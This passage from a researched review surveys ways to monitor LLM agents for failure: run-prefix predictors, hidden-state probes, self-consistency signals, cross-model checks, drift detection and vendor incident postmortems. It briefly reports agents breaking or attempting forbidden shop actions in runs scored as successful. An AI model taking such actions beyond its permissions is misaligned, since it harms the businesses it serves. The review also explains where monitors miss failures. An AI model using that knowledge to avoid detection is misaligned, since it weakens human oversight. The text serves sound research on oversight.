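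Huang and colleagues measure accuracy by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores the share of prefixes with the label 1. These are the results for $H = 3$:

| Benchmark | Runs | Tasks | Guessing | Network given only tool names and status | PrefixGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
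| WebArena (websites) | 6,047 | 812 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 10,832 | 392 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| SkillsBench (varied skills) | 10,951 | 89 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 34,397 | 89 | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.56 |

PrefixGuard also beat this simpler network, and three standard methods for finding anomalies in computer logs, at all the other horizons. A version that skipped the event types and used the words directly did slightly better on average, so the event types did not cause the improvement. They are there to let an operator follow the monitor's assessment as a path through a small diagram of states. In one τ²-bench run, a customer's phone could not send picture messages, and the monitor raised an alarm at step 13 of 20. The run returned to the same high-risk state at step 19 because the agent kept repeating repairs and left the network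 mode on 2G.

Huang and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V4-Pro predict, for 200 prefixes from each benchmark, whether the run would fail within three steps. It scored 0.45 on WebArena and 0.40 on τ²-bench, but only 0.08 on SkillsBench and 0.11 on TerminalBench, close to guessing. This is weaker evidence against LLM monitors than it looks, because a model could correctly predict that a run would fail but not when. The LLMs in Baidya and colleagues' study only had to predict eventual failure, and they did much better.

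Huang and colleagues used separate runs to set PrefixGuard's alarm threshold, aiming to flag about 10% of successful runs. The average lead time includes all failed runs, with a lead time of zero for those the monitor missed.

| Benchmark | Failure predicted | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Within 3 steps | 51% | 7% | 4% |
| WebArena | At any time | 66% | 9% | 40% |
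| τ²-bench | Within 3 steps | 100% | 12% | 17% |
| τ²-bench | At any time | 88% | 11% | 55% |
| SkillsBench | Within 3 steps | 74% | 9% | 6% |
| SkillsBench | At any time | 70% | 10% | 56% |
| TerminalBench | Within 3 steps | 96% | 10% | 22% |
| TerminalBench | At any time | 88% | 11% | 62% |

High recall is of little use here without lead time. One of the log methods caught every failed run on three of the benchmarks, but its average lead time was only 4–8%. The share of alarms that are right also depends on how often the agent fails. On TerminalBench, where about two-thirds of the runs failed, about 95% of the three-step alarms were right. For an agent that failed 10% of the time, only about half would be right.

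Training a monitor on final results also teaches it to treat successful runs as safe, even when the agent broke or tried to break a rule along the way. Huang and colleagues checked τ²-bench's retail runs against five rules, such as cancelling an order only while it is pending. Agents broke or tried to break at least one rule in 21 of 265 successful runs, and in five of these the shop's software never rejected the forbidden action.

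### Reading the model's internal activity

For each token, every layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, its hidden state. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from these numbers. If $h$ is the hidden state, a typical probe estimates

$$\Pr(\text{problem}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The model computes $h$ anyway, so a probe adds almost no cost. However, an operator needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell closed models do not normally provide.

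Computing semantic entropy directly takes 5 to 10 sampled answers per question. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a probe that, once trained, needs no extra samples. They had a model answer each question once, then sampled ten more answers and computed their semantic entropy. The probe learned to predict from the first answer's hidden state whether the entropy would be high or low. It could also predict this from the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model began to answer.

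Such a probe can be trained on the model's own answers, without the correct ones. Kossen and colleagues tested five models on four sets of questions. On question sets they had not been trained on, their probes worked better than probes trained on whether answers were correct, but not as well as sampling. The tests covered only individual answers to questions, so they do not show whether a probe can monitor an agent through a long task.

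Khan and Khan compared two ways to monitor Gemma 4 E4B as it worked through several steps. One was a probe that used hidden states from layer 28 of 42, averaged over the last ten tokens. The other called the same model again to read the last three steps and classify them as on track, looping, drifting or stuck. These extra calls took about 11% of the running time, while the probe added no measurable delay.

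The probe had an AUROC of 0.84 on examples left out of its training, but the dataset contained just 35 examples, 10 of them degraded. That score was the best from the four layers the researchers tried, and the lowest was 0.72. In a second round of data collection, only 3 of 32 examples were degraded, too few to calculate a meaningful AUROC. The reader supplied all the labels, so the 0.84 measures how well the probe matched the reader's labels and can't show that either one recognises bad reasoning.

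Khan and Khan then let each monitor give the model advice on six reasoning tasks, none of which used tools, with three runs per task and condition. Quality improved by an average of 0.47 standard deviations with the probe and 0.05 with the reader. But the results varied so much between tasks that this difference could easily be due to chance. Gemma also graded its own work.

### Are they recognising hard tasks?

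A trained monitor will use any pattern that predicts the result, including patterns that reveal nothing about the agent's reasoning. Run length can be one of these. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs by coding agents were 12.6–82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and benchmark. A monitor trained on these runs would learn to treat length as a warning.

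*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found the same pattern in 19 agents when it pooled all the tasks. It then compared the agents within each of the 416 tasks that some solved and others failed. The agents that succeeded took more steps, 44 on average, than those that failed.

A made-up example shows how both results can be true. Suppose successful runs take 22 steps on an easy task and 62 on a hard one, and failed runs take two fewer steps on each task. If 90 of 100 runs succeed on the easy task and 10 of 100 on the hard one, successful runs average 26 steps and failed runs 56. Failed runs are shorter on each task but more than twice as long on average overall, because most of them come from the hard task.

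The comparison within tasks has its own confound, because the successful and failed runs came from different agents, and capable agents may work for longer. The comparison shows that length is a poor warning sign across agents, but not whether one agent's longer attempts at a task are better or worse than its shorter ones.

Differences between agents can also make a predictor look better than it is. In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, Banerjee and Raichura (2026) trained a classifier on 12 features of coding runs, including the number of steps, message length and the share of steps with errors. They used it to compare agents' strategies rather than to raise alarms, but it predicted success with an AUROC of 0.69 over 9,191 runs. The six agents succeeded on between 15% and 43% of their runs. Knowing only which agent produced each run would give an AUROC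 of about 0.65, and message length alone might often identify the agent.

PrefixGuard could have learned similar shortcuts. TerminalBench has nearly 400 runs for each of its 89 tasks, and every test task also appears in the training data. The words in the first few steps may be enough to identify a task that agents usually fail, or a model that usually fails. This would explain why the version that predicts failure at any time warns so early. When it caught a failure on TerminalBench, 71% of the run remained on average.

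Another test by Huang and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained a model on the average word counts of all steps so far, which preserve the subject of a task but not the order of events. It predicted eventual failure as well as PrefixGuard did, with an AUPRC within 0.005 of PrefixGuard's on all four benchmarks. But averaging also preserves words such as "error", so the result doesn't prove that PrefixGuard recognises tasks. A better test would compare successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did this, their own simple predictor looked much weaker.

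### Accidental clues in the data

Labels for individual steps may avoid these problems, but they can introduce others. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined benchmarks in which a judge has to find the step that caused a failure. One, Who&When Pro, creates failures by instructing an agent to make a mistake at a chosen step and then letting it continue.

A judge should have to compare steps to recognise many of these mistakes. In one run, the agent announces that a book is ready to be put down, although an earlier step shows that it has not found the book. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-based classifier that scores each step without seeing the task or any other step. It found the planted mistake in all 311 runs by the agent ALFAgent and in 95% of 3,276 runs by another agent, smolagents. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found 59% of ALFAgent's mistakes. The words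 that most influenced the classifier included "already", "so" and "now".

An even simpler clue in ALFAgent's runs was that the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step, because of how the benchmark resumed a run after planting the mistake. Choosing the last step with any reasoning identified the faulty step 99.7% of the time.

Xu and Gao then trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B, on the labels from these runs. Both found at least 99.7% of the mistakes. When the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the faulty step, accuracy fell by 98–99 points for the smaller model and 31–36 points for the larger. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had not been trained on these labels, lost 4 and 9 points. The trained models had relied heavily on where the reasoning stopped, which was not apparent from their near-perfect scores.

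A second benchmark, AFTraj, mixes planted mistakes with naturally occurring failures. Judges had to raise their first alarm at the exact turn where the failure began. The probe in this test was a classifier trained on the hidden states of Qwen3-8B as it read 1,264 other trajectories.

| Judge | Planted mistakes found (of 108) | Natural failures found (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that sees only the current turn | 66% | 20% |
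| Probe of Qwen3-8B | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 55% |

The probe has the best overall score because two-thirds of the failures are planted, but it does much worse than the LLMs on natural ones. The kind of task may explain some of this, since all the coding failures were planted and most of the natural failures came from tool-using agents. Among the 68 tool-using failures, the probe's gap between planted and natural failures shrank from 47 points to 8.5, which could be chance. Even so, results from planted faults, such as the step judge finding all 200 in *trajectory-judge*, need confirmation on natural failures.

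### Does a monitor still work on something new?

Testing on new tasks prevents a monitor from succeeding by memorising which tasks are hard. Baidya and colleagues did this for both kinds of agent run, with 168 new tasks in AppWorld and 274 in ALFWorld. Their results on these tasks are better evidence of general warning signs than PrefixGuard's, although the monitor could still give a warning because a new task resembles a hard one from training.

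However, the same seven models, ranging from the small GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-5, produced the AppWorld runs for both training and testing. A monitor that recognised a weak model by its style would therefore have an advantage even on new tasks. Baidya and colleagues leave testing on unfamiliar models to later work, and Huang and colleagues have tested neither new tasks nor new agents.

A probe needs retraining for each new model, because the same position in two models' hidden states can mean different things. A monitor that reads text can process another agent's runs, but different tool names or error messages may make it less accurate. PrefixGuard also needs a new program to extract the details whenever the log format changes.

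Baidya and colleagues expect that a new kind of task or agent may require retraining, and suggest using an LLM's own estimates until there are enough finished runs to train on. In their smallest collection, the donation conversations, the trained system's best accuracy was 77.5% with 813 training examples, compared with 71.6% for the best LLM. The test contained only 102 conversations, so the lead amounts to six conversations, which is weak evidence that 813 examples are enough.

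## When do all the signals stay quiet although the agent is wrong?

Suppose someone had saved the March 2025 hosting invoices under the name "March 2026", and finance had never sent its message. In all ten runs, the agent opens the file whose name matches the request, adds up the column correctly and reports $41,200. The runs agree, the agent doesn't contradict itself, its confidence is high, and it makes no needless calls. None of the signals reveals that the answer is wrong, just as none does when an agent carries out a wrong plan correctly.

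### Same answers, different truths

A signal computed only from a model's own outputs measures how strongly the model favors an answer. If the model strongly favors a wrong answer, the signal looks the same as it would for a correct one.

Imagine two models in two offices. Each gets the same question about hosting costs, and each answers "$41,200" nine times out of ten and "$47,900" the other time. The first office really spent $41,200 and the second spent $47,900, so the first model is usually right and the second usually wrong. The semantic entropy is 0.33 nats for both. The same goes for any other score $f$ computed from the sampled answers $A$. Because the answers have the same distribution in both offices,

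$$\Pr\left(f(A) > \tau \mid \text{office 1}\right) = \Pr\left(f(A) > \tau \mid \text{office 2}\right)$$

for every alarm threshold $\tau$. The alarm goes off equally often in both, and the AUROC for telling the two models apart is exactly 0.5. Taking more samples gives a better estimate of the nine-to-one split, but no information about which figure is true.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, prove a similar result for two models that judge pairs of opposite statements. If both models accept one statement and reject its opposite, their verdicts look the same whether both are right or both are wrong, so you can't tell from the verdicts alone how often the models share this kind of error.

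Agreement between runs can still be useful on average. For three of Mehta's four models, about 88% of the answers on which three runs agreed were correct, so a monitor could assign that confidence to each of them, but it could not use agreement to tell which 12% were wrong.

### How common are confident errors?

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's preferred answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning. They counted these errors on two sets of factual questions, using Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of larger models' errors.

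They then tested how well several signals separated each type of error from correct answers. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across both question sets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

| Signal | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
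| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy is bad at detecting self-consistent errors almost by definition, because it ranks them among the safest answers. The probes did better, so these errors may leave some trace in a model's hidden states. The probes may also have learned to recognise the kinds of question that models tend to get wrong.

The number of self-consistent errors depends on the sampling settings. Tan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely answers likelier. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers with probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1. At 0.5, they become 94% and 6%. Fifteen samples would then all give the likelier answer about 40% of the time, compared with 4% at temperature 1. Sampling at a higher temperature would have exposed some of these errors.

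Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found many confident errors even at temperature 1. Fifty-three people in a graduate computer science course collected 265,000 answers from GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of these high-agreement cases, compared with 52% of all cases, so high agreement was very weak evidence that an answer was right.

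Agreement was more informative on AIME, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, than on GPQA, where samples coincide more easily because there are only four options. Reasoning also helped, as 28% of GPT-4.1 mini's high-agreement GPQA answers were wrong when it reasoned in writing first, compared with 39% when it answered directly. In a smaller test of newer models, with 48 questions and ten samples each, 20% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's high-agreement answers were wrong, as were 36% of Claude Opus 4.7's. Ding notes that some of the benchmark's official answers may be wrong, which would make all these error rates too high.

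### Errors that build on earlier errors

A false statement can lead a model to make more. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, had open models write long factual answers and used Claude with web search to check each claim. In answers that contained both true and false claims, Qwen3-8B's next claim was false 50% of the time after a false claim and 29% of the time after a true one.

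Chakrabarti tested whether semantic entropy can detect these follow-on errors, using 25 separately sampled answers to each prompt. A small entailment model classified each answer as supporting a given claim, contradicting it or doing neither, and the score was the entropy over these three groups. Across four Qwen3 models, the average entropy was 0.26–0.37 nats for the first false claim in an answer and 0.17–0.26 nats, or 28–34% lower, for false claims that came straight after another false claim. These follow-on claims were also nearly four times as common as first false claims (10,900 compared with 2,858). Chakrabarti concludes that detectors based on a model's own outputs cannot detect the errors that matter most.

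The evidence doesn't go that far, because the comparison includes only false claims and so can't show how well entropy separates false claims from true ones. The scoring may also explain some of the drop. If none of the 25 answers mentions a claim, they all count as neutral and the entropy is 0, as it would be if all 25 supported the claim. A detail invented to fit an earlier invention is unlikely to appear in a fresh answer, so it could get a low score even though the model does not consistently believe it. Counting unmentioned claims as unsupported might catch such details. Chakrabarti describes a second check, SelfCheck, which asks a model whether the claim is consistent with the other answers, but reports no scores for it.

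The claim that bigger models are less reliable is also poorly supported. It relies on the relative rise in false claims between the start and end of an answer. These are the results for the Qwen3 models on LongFact++, a set of general factual prompts, with the last column calculated from the other two:

| Parameters | False claims at the start | Relative rise | False claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
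| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% |

The largest model made the fewest false claims at both the start and the end. Its relative rise is large mainly because it started from such a low rate. Chakrabarti tested three model families on three sets of prompts, and in all nine combinations the largest model ended with a lower rate than the smallest. The effect of one false claim on the next follows the same pattern. As model size increased from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the risk of a false claim right after another rose from 1.4 to 1.7 times the risk without one, but the difference between the two risks stayed at 20–21 percentage points.

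The tests covered open models with up to 32 billion parameters, writing factual English with their reasoning mode off. The entropy test used only Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. None of the tests used agents, so the results don't show how follow-on errors affect the signals in a run with tools.

### When failed runs agree

Bouchard and Chauhan provide direct evidence on agents. Their judge model compared pairs of runs of the same task from the three customer-service datasets:

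| Result of the two runs | Pairs | Judged to have the same outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeeded | 1,219 | 95% |
| One succeeded, one failed | 1,029 | 22% |
| Both failed | 1,918 | 40% |

In this comparison, disagreement was much stronger evidence of failure than agreement was of success. When the judge found different outcomes, at least one run had failed in about 97% of pairs. When it found the same outcome, both runs had succeeded in only 54% of pairs, and both had failed in 36%. Agreement would be stronger evidence of success for a better agent, since most of these runs failed.

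Many failures therefore remain detectable, because on tasks that an agent failed in all four attempts, the first run agreed with an average of only 40% of its three repeats. It can have agreed with all three on at most 40% of those tasks, and would have done so on only 6% if the agreements were independent. Some of the agreement also comes from outcomes that an operator can see without repeating the task. The judge is told to count two runs as equivalent if both refuse the request for the same reason or both hand the customer over to someone else. The 40% is less certain than the 95%, because the database check of the judge's accuracy left out pairs of failures.

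Average agreement was also 40% on tasks that an agent completed in some attempts but not others. Like Lee's comparison of tool choices, this measure could not distinguish tasks an agent always fails from tasks it might complete on another try. Qwen2.5-7B failed 31 of the 50 airline tasks on every attempt, and its action sequences were about as similar on those tasks (0.50) as on the 18 with mixed results (0.46). A weak agent may repeat the same unsuccessful procedure.

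### Does asking a second model help?

A second model can expose a confident error if it doesn't make the same mistake. Gorbett and colleagues calculate how often it will fail to do so. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors. The share that both accept is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)} .$$

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, 4% of false claims get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the share rises to 9.8%. Using more accurate models can reduce that share more than using models whose errors are less correlated. A pair with a correlation of 0.26 would reduce it to 8.2%, while a pair with the original correlation but error rates of 15% would reduce it to 6.8%.

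Their experiments with 15 open models fit this calculation. With one kind of probe, errors had an average correlation of 0.26 for pairs from different model families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another kind of probe, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families. The researchers also examined the models' direct yes-or-no answers, correcting for a tendency to say yes. On three datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, compared with under 3% on a set of simple factual statements.

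Shared errors are especially common on multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong option, and that more accurate models do this more often. Some of this happens because certain options are more tempting or appear in a favoured position. Ding allowed for each model's habit of favouring certain letters and still found overlap between models from different companies. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both answered 14 questions wrong and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, when about 5 matches were expected. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 matched on 6 of 12, which could be chance.

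Voting among many models can do worse than using the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Shared errors may be only part of the reason the vote did worse, since it gave weak models as much weight as strong ones.

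Choosing among several models' answers can't help if all of them are wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, found that this happens on some open-ended mathematics and coding problems but almost never on multiple-choice questions. The difference appeared even when the same science questions were asked in both formats, probably because at least one model in a large group will usually guess the right option on a multiple-choice question.

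Tan and colleagues give the best evidence for using a second model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Adding a probe of a second model's hidden states raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88. The second model's ability mattered more than its family. For one set of answers by Qwen2.5-7B, the original probe scored 0.825. Adding a model with 3 billion parameters raised this to 0.836 or 0.845, depending on the family, while adding one with 70 billion raised it to 0.879 and one with 72 billion to 0.869.

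### Varying the question

Rewording a question can expose errors that depend on one phrasing, which repeating the question would miss. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, distinguish confabulations, which change with the phrasing or the random seed, from errors that a model has learned from widespread misconceptions. The model will probably repeat a learned misconception even when the question is reworded.

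Ding shuffled the answer options for 48 GPQA questions and sampled each order 50 times. The most common answer kept the same content across the orders on only 35% of questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models also tended to avoid option D, whatever it contained. Part of their agreement before the shuffling therefore came from the position of the options.

Another approach is to ask about the opposite claim. If a model accepts both that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater, a monitor can detect an error without doing any arithmetic. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of yes-or-no answers, corrected for the tendency to say yes, both models also accepted the opposite claim in 30–78% of their shared errors, depending on the dataset. In some of the rest, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which this check can't distinguish from correct answers.

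Changing the form of the answer can also make identical errors slightly less common. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models translate programming tasks into formal specifications. When two specifications were both wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 25.2% of the time if they used the same formal language and 21.9% if they used different ones. On a second benchmark, the figures were 10.1% and 5.7%.

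These tests can also raise false alarms, because a model may answer the original question correctly and the changed one wrongly. This happened often when Hegde changed a number in the question.

### Checking against the world

The argument about the two offices does not apply to an outside check, because the check's result depends on the truth. For example, a bank statement would show $41,200 in the first office and $47,900 in the second. Suppose runs agree on 100 answers, of which 88 are right, and a check rejects 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. About 84 right answers and 2 wrong ones would pass, so 97% of the accepted answers would be right.

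The best check depends on the task. A coding agent can run tests, but a wrong program may pass a test that the agent wrote from the same misunderstanding. For tasks that change records, τ²-bench repeats the agent's tool calls in a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with what the correct actions produce. An operator seldom knows the correct actions in advance, but can check narrower facts, such as whether a refund exceeds the original payment.

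Retrieved evidence is useful only if its source is reliable. An agent can base a confident answer on a false document, as the earlier experiments with corrupted search results showed. Bouchard and Chauhan cite research by Xuan and colleagues (2026) in which tools that supplied evidence made agents overconfident, while tools that checked the agents' work could reduce overconfidence. Reading an agent's visible reasoning can reveal a bad assumption, but this helps less as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

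The agent would probably choose the same mislabelled spreadsheet if the request were reworded, and a second model would probably trust the file name too. Checking the invoice dates in the file would expose the mistake.

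## Can the same signals reveal that a deployed agent is getting worse over weeks?

If the hosting agent opened the wrong spreadsheet in 2% of runs in April and 10% in June, an operator could detect the change only by comparing June's runs as a group with April's. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes this as asking whether a system's behaviour has changed, rather than whether one answer is good. This is easier in one respect than judging a single run, because a signal too weak to identify a bad run can still shift visibly when averaged over thousands. But the shift doesn't show whether the agent has got worse, or whether the cause is the model, the prompt, the tools or the requests.

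### Comparing this week with a baseline

A baseline is a record of how the agent behaved while it was working well. A basic monitoring procedure has four steps:

1. Have the agent repeat a fixed set of test tasks with known answers on a schedule, such as once a week.
2. Sample live runs and record signals such as the share with repeated tool calls, the mix of tools, stated confidence, and how often people correct the agent.
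3. Measure how far each figure is from its baseline. Subtraction is enough for a rate, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence can compare two mixes of tools.
4. Raise an alarm when a difference is larger than ordinary variation would explain.

The test tasks measure success directly, but they include only some of the kinds of work people ask for. The full range appears only in live runs, which usually have no right answer to check against.

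AWS's guidance page *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends much the same approach, with a baseline of two to four weeks, but cites no study to support that period. The exact alarm thresholds in vendors' posts also lack published support, so an operator has to derive thresholds from the agent's own variation.

### How many tasks are enough?

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of 200 independent test tasks. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in that figure, is

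$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} \approx 0.028,$$

or 2.8 percentage points. The baseline has a similar error. If success has really fallen to 75%, the difference between the two measurements has a standard error of about 4.2 points, nearly as large as the fall itself. A rule that allows false alarms in 5% of comparisons would catch this fall only about a third of the time.

To catch a fall from $p_0$ to $p_1$ four times out of five, with the same rate of false alarms, each measurement needs about

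$$n = (1.645 + 0.842)^2\,\frac{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_0-p_1)^2}$$

tasks. The first number sets the false-alarm rate at 5% and the second sets the chance of detection at 80%. A five-point fall requires about 860 tasks.

Repeating the same tasks each time reduces this number because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out, leaving only the variation between runs. The last column of the table applies when 70% of the tasks always succeed at baseline, 10% always fail, and 20% succeed half the time, and when a decline doesn't change the amount of variation between runs.

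| Fall from 80% | New tasks each time | Same tasks each time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 230 | 60 |
| 5 points | 860 | 250 |
| 3 points | 2,300 | 690 |
| 1 point | 20,000 | 6,200 |

The drawback of this saving is that the result applies only to those tasks. Even with a 5% false-alarm rate, weekly tests produce two or three false alarms a year.

### Adding up small falls

Comparing each week separately wastes information, because several slightly bad weeks in a row are stronger evidence than one. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which goes back to a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page, keeps a running total of the shortfalls. With a baseline of 80% and a success rate of $x_t$ percent in week $t$, the total could be

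$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + (80 - x_t) - 2.5\right),$$

with an alarm when it exceeds 8. The 2.5 is half of the five-point fall that the operator wants to detect, and it keeps ordinary variation from adding up.

If the weekly rates are 81, 79, 76, 74, 77 and 73, the CUSUM totals are 0, 0, 1.5, 5, 5.5 and 10, so the alarm goes off in week six. A rule that required a single week to fall three standard errors, or 8.5 points, below the baseline would not have raised an alarm. With 200 independent tasks a week and an accurate baseline, both rules would raise a false alarm roughly once a decade. On average, the CUSUM chart would detect a lasting five-point fall in about four weeks, and the single-week rule would take about nine.

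An inaccurate baseline can cause a false alarm. If the agent's true rate was 77% all along and a lucky first measurement gave 80%, the total would rise by an average of half a point a week until it set off the alarm.

*Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes fixed baselines, which suit a stable system, from adaptive ones, which are updated as the system changes. AWS recommends a rolling baseline because an agent's normal behaviour changes, and a frozen baseline would eventually flag every day as abnormal. But a rolling baseline can hide a slow decline. If success falls by half a point every week, each week is only 1.25 points below the average of the previous four, even after the agent has lost 10 points. It seems safer to use a rolling baseline for live behaviour and keep the original one for the test tasks.

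### What can live runs add?

Signals from live runs are weaker evidence than graded tasks, but there are far more of them. In the phone-app tests described earlier, loops occurred in about 65% of failed runs and 21% of successful ones. At those rates, a fall in success from 80% to 75% would raise the share of runs with a loop from 29.8% to 32.0%. An operator would need about 5,500 runs in each period to detect this rise. That is over six times the 860 graded tasks, but nobody would have to grade the runs.

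The calculation assumes that the relationship between loops and failure stays the same. But a new model version might loop less and fail more, or call its tools in a different order and work just as well. A change in a live signal is therefore a reason to grade some recent runs.

### When the requests change

An agent can also look worse because people have started asking for harder things. Suppose it succeeds on 90% of easy requests and 60% of hard ones. If easy requests fall from two-thirds of the total to half, its overall success rate falls from 80% to 75%, even though it is no worse at either kind. Comparing each kind of request with its own baseline avoids mistaking this shift for a decline in the agent, as does running the agent regularly on a fixed set of test tasks.

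A fixed test set can miss an agent's decline when the right answers change. The PyCon DE talk *The Day the Agent Started Lying (Politely)* describes an agent that sorts customer-support tickets by urgency. A ticket about logging in usually meant that a customer was locked out. After the company launches a new way to log in, such a ticket often needs only a 15-minute change of settings, but the agent keeps marking these tickets as urgent. The agent hasn't changed, yet more of its decisions are wrong. Old test tickets would show no decline because their labels still match the agent's answers.

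The speaker tracks six signals, including the entropy of the agent's choice between priorities, changes in the tickets' vocabulary, and how often people override its decisions. In the demonstration, the share of tickets that the agent declines to classify changes first. The tickets are synthetic, though the speaker says they imitate patterns seen in real use.

The talk recommends watching after one alarm and investigating after two. If each of the six signals had a 5% chance of a false alarm each week, and they were independent, at least one would go off in 26% of weeks and at least two in 3%. But some of these signals measure nearly the same thing, so two or more false alarms would coincide in more than 3% of weeks.

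### What happened when real services got worse?

In early August 2025, some users reported that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three faults in the systems that run the models:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic.
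- From 25 August, a configuration error occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code.
- A change deployed at about the same time exposed a compiler bug that sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration.

Users noticed the decline first, but Anthropic could not initially tell their reports from the usual complaints, and opened an investigation only in late August. Its routine evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also says that it relied too much on noisy evaluations, and that its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the problems occurred. The faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, so no single cause was clear from the reports. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the problem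 as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

The first fault also affected too few requests to show up in an average. Even if every misrouted request had failed, an 80% success rate would have dropped by only 0.64 points, and detecting a drop that small takes nearly 50,000 tasks per measurement. But the harm was concentrated among certain users, because once one of their requests went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. Testing each group of servers separately would have required far fewer tasks. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

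OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex, that autumn. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), Tibo and the Codex team write that neither their own use nor the main product statistics had shown a problem. They asked staff to use the same setup as customers, linked user reports to the hardware behind each conversation, and ran evaluations on every type of hardware. They found several small faults rather than a single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

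Part of the apparent decline came from changes in how people used Codex. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. More sessions used compaction over time, and evaluations confirmed that performance fell with each compaction in a session. Users also connected more tools. A test set of short sessions with few tools would have missed both effects.

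Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had another episode in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the product:

| Change | In effect | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| A bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices |
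| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Lower coding quality |

Users again drew attention to the decline. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported their complaints nine days before Anthropic published its explanation. Evaluations had shown that the first change reduced quality slightly, which Anthropic accepted in exchange for speed and later called the wrong trade-off. Weeks of testing found no harm from the third change. A 3% drop appeared in one evaluation only when Anthropic ran a broader set during its investigation. If that means three percentage points from a baseline of 80%, the table above suggests that a fixed test would need about 700 tasks to detect it reliably.

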